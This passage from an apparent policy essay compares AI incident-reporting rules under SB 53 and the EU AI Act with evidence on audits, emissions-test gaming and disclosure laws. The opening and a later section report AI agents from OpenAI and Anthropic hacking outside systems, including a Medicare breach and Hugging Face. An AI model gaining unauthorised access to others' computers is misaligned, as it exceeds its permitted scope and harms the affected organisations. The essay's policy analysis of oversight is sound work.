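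The breach probably doesn't count as a "serious incident" under the EU Act either, since it isn't known to have caused any of the harms in the Act's definition. The Code of Practice comes closer to covering it, with a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach" involving a model, including cyberattacks. OpenAI could argue that the breach wasn't serious, or that the AI Act didn't apply to an internal agent. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". An agent with access to the live internet seems closer to those conditions than to a laboratory, although the Act's definition of the phrase refers to systems tested for their intended purpose.

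OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If the state definitions had covered it, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August. OpenAI waited until 10 September. But the reports would have gone to officials in California, New York or Illinois, and none of the state laws requires a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's model has hacked it.

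A broader definition would have a different drawback, because most of the events developers reported would be trivial. If OpenAI reviewed a billion runs and one in a million contained some unauthorised action, it would have 1,000 events to report, and a state office could easily miss the important ones. A reasonable compromise would be to require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer, whether or not it does damage. Engineers can recognise that event in a log, and officials could learn from small break-ins before a large one happened.

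The deadlines also begin only when a developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one. None of the definitions sets a standard for how hard the developer has to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened, in a review of old runs, and a company that did no such review would have had nothing to report.

### What developers have done

Safety frameworks are the most visible requirement of these laws, but California's legislature states in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted and published them voluntarily. New York's act contains nearly the same sentence. The laws therefore didn't cause those companies to write their frameworks, though they may have caused others to publish one. They also created new duties, such as submitting confidential summaries of internal risks, reporting incidents and protecting employees who report dangers.

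In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored the earlier frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries. None scored above 35%, and the companies generally hadn't given a number for how much risk they would tolerate. SaferAI's criteria are much stricter than the state laws, so a framework with a low score could still be legal. Scoring the frameworks again in 2028 and comparing the results could show whether they had become more exact or vaguer once companies could be fined for breaking them.

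In February 2026, Fortune reported the first well-known allegation under SB 53, a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cyber capability, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own harmful aims. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, which a court could decide. SB 53 leaves it to the developer to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

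Incident reports would be better evidence of what goes wrong, but the public can't see them because all three states exempt them from their open-records laws. California must publish anonymised totals from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and Illinois from January 2029. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported no incidents, had none that met the definition, or failed to report some. This is a form of null compliance, although here the state knows which reports it has received.

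OpenAI's conduct after the Medicare breach is hard to attribute to any of these laws. The company looked through its old runs and told the Australian government about an event that California's definition probably didn't cover. It may have wanted to avoid a worse scandal or to limit its liability under ordinary computer-crime law. The disclosure took four weeks, which suggests that voluntary reporting isn't a good substitute for a deadline.

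The EU may produce the first real test of enforcement. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. The hacked companies included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three others. An investigation wouldn't show that either company had broken the law. But if the Commission decided that the research exemption doesn't cover agents that can reach the internet, every developer would have a reason to do the safety work of restricting and monitoring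 its internal agents.

### Who should set the threshold?

The main argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that nobody knows yet which tests predict a catastrophe. If lawmakers had written a virology test into SB 53 in 2025, it might have become outdated before the law took effect, and developers would still have had to run it. A company can replace a poor test in a week, and it knows things about its models that officials don't. Coglianese and Crum defend management duties in general on similar grounds.

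This argument is stronger for tests than for thresholds. Choosing a good test takes technical knowledge, but deciding what chance of 50 deaths is acceptable is a judgment about other people's lives. The developer earns money by accepting a higher chance, and it is under pressure from competitors. In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The company argued, in part, that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. That may be true, but any developer can give that reason at any time, and SB 53 required only that the company publish and explain the change.

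Lawmakers could limit this freedom and still leave the tests to developers. They could require each developer to state in its framework what yearly chance of a catastrophe it considers acceptable, and why it thinks its model is below that level. The estimates would be rough, and some would be little better than guesses. But officials could compare them, and a developer that wanted to raise its acceptable chance from 0.1% to 1% would have to say so. It would also help if a weaker threshold took effect only 60 days after publication. A developer then couldn't weaken its threshold for a model that was about to be released, and an outside evaluator would have time to object.

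## Which kinds of rule have measurably changed what companies do?

Nobody appears to have published a study that tests companies' systems before and after any of the AI laws now in force took effect. A researcher would need such tests to find out whether a law changed companies' behaviour. Studies of New York City's law count the audits that employers posted, but those counts can't show whether a vendor repaired its tool. The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's new law haven't taken effect yet, and the states keep developers' incident reports confidential.

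The best evidence therefore comes from rules and tests outside AI law, some of them decades old. None closely resembles a law on hiring software or frontier models, but in each case someone recorded what companies did afterwards.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, including the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024 and their second a year later.

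Between the first and second rounds of audits, negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of the platforms, and its second-year figures include four that had not been audited under the Act before.

The percentages also seem to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion, since the three kinds of opinion add up to 100%. Auditors often decline to judge a duty that the European Commission is investigating. For example, if they gave negative opinions on 11 of 100 duties in the first year and declined to judge five of those 11 in the second, the negative share would fall from 11% to about 6% (6 of 95) without any platform changing anything.

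Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the consulting firm FTI gave X, formerly Twitter, the only negative opinions of the first audit round on the duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks. FTI found, among other gaps, that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm and advertising affected those risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired a different auditor, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. In KPMG's count for the second year, X has no negative opinion on any individual duty.

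The DSA includes rules to protect auditors' independence, such as a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that saw X replace FTI may be more cautious about giving a negative opinion.

The auditors also left much of the standard to their clients. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, mostly copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's first suspension was a 24-hour block after seven violations in a year. EY didn't say whether seven was too many, and its contract ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. Auditors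 of AI developers' safety frameworks in Illinois will be in a similar position from 2028.

Different auditors also accepted very different evidence for the same duty, so a platform can get a worse result because its auditor was more candid. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. TikTok's auditor admitted that it lacked the evidence to tell whether users' settings had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year, and it gave a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditor gave a positive conclusion, saying it had confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform could tell minors from adults, but it published no accuracy figure or method.

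DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* describes a similar problem with the duty to let influencers label paid content. All eight platforms it compared passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), which analyses all 19 first-round reports, adds that platforms are hard to compare because they use different formats and metrics.

The audits do record some changes. KPMG reports that platforms set up contact points and supported more languages, often halfway through the audit year. Auditors also stopped giving negative opinions on the duties specific to recommendation algorithms. But those duties mainly concern explaining the algorithm and offering users a choice. Holznagel also quotes EY as saying that it gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithms. A positive opinion therefore doesn't mean that an algorithm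 has become safer.

The Commission's own investigations have had clearer consequences, though only a few. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a €120 million fine on X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. Some of the audit evidence may have helped the Commission, but the published reports don't show how much.

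### Naming the makers of face analysis software

Researchers have measured AI products before and after a public test at least once, without any law requiring it. In May 2017, the Gender Shades study tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that classified faces as male or female. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

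Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study hadn't named. The table shows the gap in error rates between the groups on which each product did worst and best:

| Company | Named in the first study | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
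| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. The software improved most for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors in the first test.

The comparison with Kairos and Amazon is weaker than it looks because nobody tested their products in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Face analysis was also improving generally, and five companies are too few to separate that trend from the effect of being named. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their new versions, which is fairly direct evidence that it influenced them.

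The improvement may also have been narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The re-test is now mainly of historical interest because the products it covered are eight years old and IBM left the market in 2020.

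The researchers did not share their set of photos with the companies, which made it harder for the companies to prepare for the second test. IBM built a similar set and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. The main difference was that IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

Amazon had a similar dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) after the company's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots in an ACLU test. The ACLU had used the product's default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that it should have used 99%, the level Amazon recommended for public safety. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy argue in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) that audits are most useful when they test a system as people really use it.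 For a hiring tool, that would mean testing at the cut-off an employer applies, which New York's audits don't do.

The named companies also had an unusually easy problem to fix. IBM and Microsoft stressed the role of training data, and their overall error rates fell along with the gaps, so they had a better product to sell. A hiring vendor that removes a bias may get no such benefit, because its customers seldom find out about the good applicants they missed. If a city tested several vendors' tools on the same set of applications, kept hidden from the vendors beforehand, and published each vendor's results, the vendors would probably make some improvements, but perhaps smaller ones than IBM and Microsoft made.

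### A laboratory test for cars

Under European car rules, a bad emissions score costs money. From 2007 the EU and its member states began to tie regulations and taxes to a car's carbon emissions, which testers calculate from its fuel consumption in a laboratory. If carmakers had left their cars unchanged, they would have paid fines averaging €1,250 per vehicle under the EU rule.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' laboratory fuel ratings with fuel purchases by more than 250,000 Dutch drivers between 2004 and 2015. For cars built before 2007, the gap between rated and actual fuel use was small and fairly stable. For 2014 models, it averaged more than 50%, so a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would typically have used over 7.5. They estimate that about 65% of the improvement in the ratings was false, so a driver whose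 car's rating fell by 2 litres per 100 kilometres saved only about 0.7 litres over that distance.

Carmakers could lower a rating without building a more efficient car. They paid the companies that ran the tests, and the rules didn't clearly forbid them to send in modified cars. According to press and industry accounts, they removed side mirrors, taped over seams and over-inflated the tyres.

For about a decade before 2007, the same laboratory test supplied the figures for consumer labels and advertisements, and the gap was still small. Publishing the figures therefore doesn't seem to have led to much cheating until governments attached penalties to them. New York's bias audit has no pass mark, so a vendor has less reason to manipulate its ratio than a carmaker had to manipulate its rating. If the city banned tools with a ratio below 0.8 but let employers choose the auditor and test data,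 more tools would probably pass the audit than would meet the threshold in use.

Most of the drivers in the Dutch data had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other drivers. But that was also true before 2007, so it can't easily explain why the gap grew. A bigger weakness is that the rules covered every carmaker in the EU, so there was no unregulated group to compare them with. The evidence for gaming is mainly that the gap began to grow when the rules arrived, and that it grew by similar amounts for all carmakers.

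The data end in May 2015, two years before the EU began to introduce road tests and a new laboratory test, so they can't show whether either test narrowed the gap. Reynaert and Sallee detected gaming by using records of ordinary driving that carmakers had no part in producing. The equivalent for a hiring tool would be employers' records of whom they interviewed.

About a third of the improvement was real, so even a test that carmakers could manipulate had some effect. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers gained from the gaming because carmakers passed on part of their savings. The public lost most of the promised cut in emissions, which Reynaert and Sallee value at $1.2 billion a year across Europe. Employers might similarly benefit if a vendor gamed the bias audit of its hiring tool and charged less for it. They would then have little reason to complain, and rejected applicants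 wouldn't know that the audit had been gamed.

### Duties to plan and to disclose

In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing the risk. The laws didn't set pollution limits or require particular equipment. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws. Factories that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more than the others did. Coglianese and Nash put the difference from similar facilities at nearly 60,000 pounds.

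This is the most encouraging result for the EU's risk management duties and for safety frameworks, which also let companies set many of their own goals. But states don't adopt environmental laws at random. A state whose voters care about pollution may also inspect its factories more often, which could explain some of the difference. The factories also reported their own releases, so some of the reported reductions may not have been real.

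It is less clear how long the effect lasted. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?*, a study of techniques that factories adopted voluntarily between 1991 and 2001, found a substantial effect that faded within four to five years unless the factory kept adopting new techniques. The study didn't test the planning laws, but its result suggests that a plan written once and never updated will have little lasting effect.

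Other programmes had mixed results. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary scheme for metal finishers, and about 300 firms joined. They could point to large reductions since 1992, but Coglianese and Nash report that many of these came before the scheme began. Anyone who evaluates California's SB 53 will also have to separate the law's effects from earlier changes, because the largest AI developers had published safety frameworks before it took effect.

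Disclosure by itself has also reduced pollution. When a federal programme began publishing large power plants' carbon dioxide emissions, those plants cut their emission rates by 7% compared with plants that didn't disclose, according to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024). Plants owned by publicly traded companies cut theirs by 10%, perhaps because their investors were watching.

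Some of the pollution may only have moved to exempt plants. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) reports that emissions rose by at least 25% at some small exempt plants. Suppose a company's large plants emit 1,000 tonnes and its exempt plants emit 100. If the large plants cut emissions by 7% and the exempt plants' emissions rise 25%, the company's total falls by only 45 tonnes, or about 4%. An employer in New York can similarly become exempt by giving a tool's score slightly less weight.

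The threat of a penalty can change what companies do before any penalty is imposed. In 1999 the EPA sued the owners of 46 power plants for breaking rules on modified older plants. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, estimated each plant's risk of being sued. Just before the lawsuits, emissions had fallen by about 10% at plants whose risk was one standard deviation higher. The plants at higher risk were often the largest emitters, so they may also have had the most room to cut.

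Bennear's method would be hard to apply to AI laws. A factory is in one state, but a vendor usually sells the same hiring tool in every state. If Illinois's law led a vendor to fix its tool for every customer, a comparison of employers in Illinois and Ohio would show no difference, even though the law had worked.

### Four features compared

The cases differ in whether the measure tracked the harm, whether an outsider chose the test, whether people could compare companies' results, and whether a bad result had a cost:

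| Case | Tracked the harm | Outsider chose the test | Results comparable | Cost of a bad result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | On one task | Yes, with hidden photos | Yes | Bad publicity | Much smaller error gaps |
| Car emissions | Well before 2007, then badly | Yes, but carmakers prepared the cars | Only on paper | Fines and taxes | About a third of the claimed gain was real |
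| Pollution planning | Roughly, by weight of chemicals | No, factories set their own goals | Yes, in a federal inventory | Small | Larger falls in reported releases |
| Power plant disclosure | Yes, at covered plants | Yes, the government | Yes | Publicity and possibly investor pressure | Emission rates fell 7% |
| DSA audits | Weakly, mostly through procedures | No, auditors relied on platforms' definitions | Hardly | Possible action by the Commission | Better opinions, few confirmed changes |

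Large penalties alone don't seem to be enough to make companies improve their products. Carmakers faced the largest penalties but produced the most misleading numbers, while face analysis companies risked mainly their reputations and made large improvements. One likely reason is that carmakers knew the test in advance and prepared their cars for it, whereas the face analysis companies never saw the test photos. But expense may explain the difference just as well, because making a car more efficient costs much more than retraining a model on a wider range of faces.

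Comparable results seem more consistently useful. The face analysis, planning and disclosure cases all had them, and all showed improvements that outsiders could measure. The evidence of change is weakest for the DSA audits, whose readers can't reliably tell which platform does better.

The planning laws worked even though factories set their own goals and faced little penalty for a poor result. Some factories probably saved money by using fewer chemicals. Factories also had to report their releases to a public federal inventory, so neighbours and journalists could see whether the plans were working. If the laws worked because of this public reporting, safety frameworks may need something similar. The anonymised incident totals that California will publish from 2027 won't be enough, because nobody will be able to use them to compare developers.

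Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most. Even if each of the four features were simply present or absent, there would be 16 combinations, and these cases cover at most five. The outcomes also differ in kind, from pounds of chemicals to auditors' opinions. Researchers may also be more likely to study a rule when its effects are striking.

Researchers could get better evidence from the EU's high-risk duties if they collect baseline prices before the duties start in December 2027. The AI Act's high-risk list includes software that prices life and health insurance but not car insurance, and some insurers sell all three. Researchers could request quotes for the same invented customers from each of these insurers before and after that date, then compare how prices changed for different groups. If unfair gaps shrank for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, the Act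 would be a likely cause.
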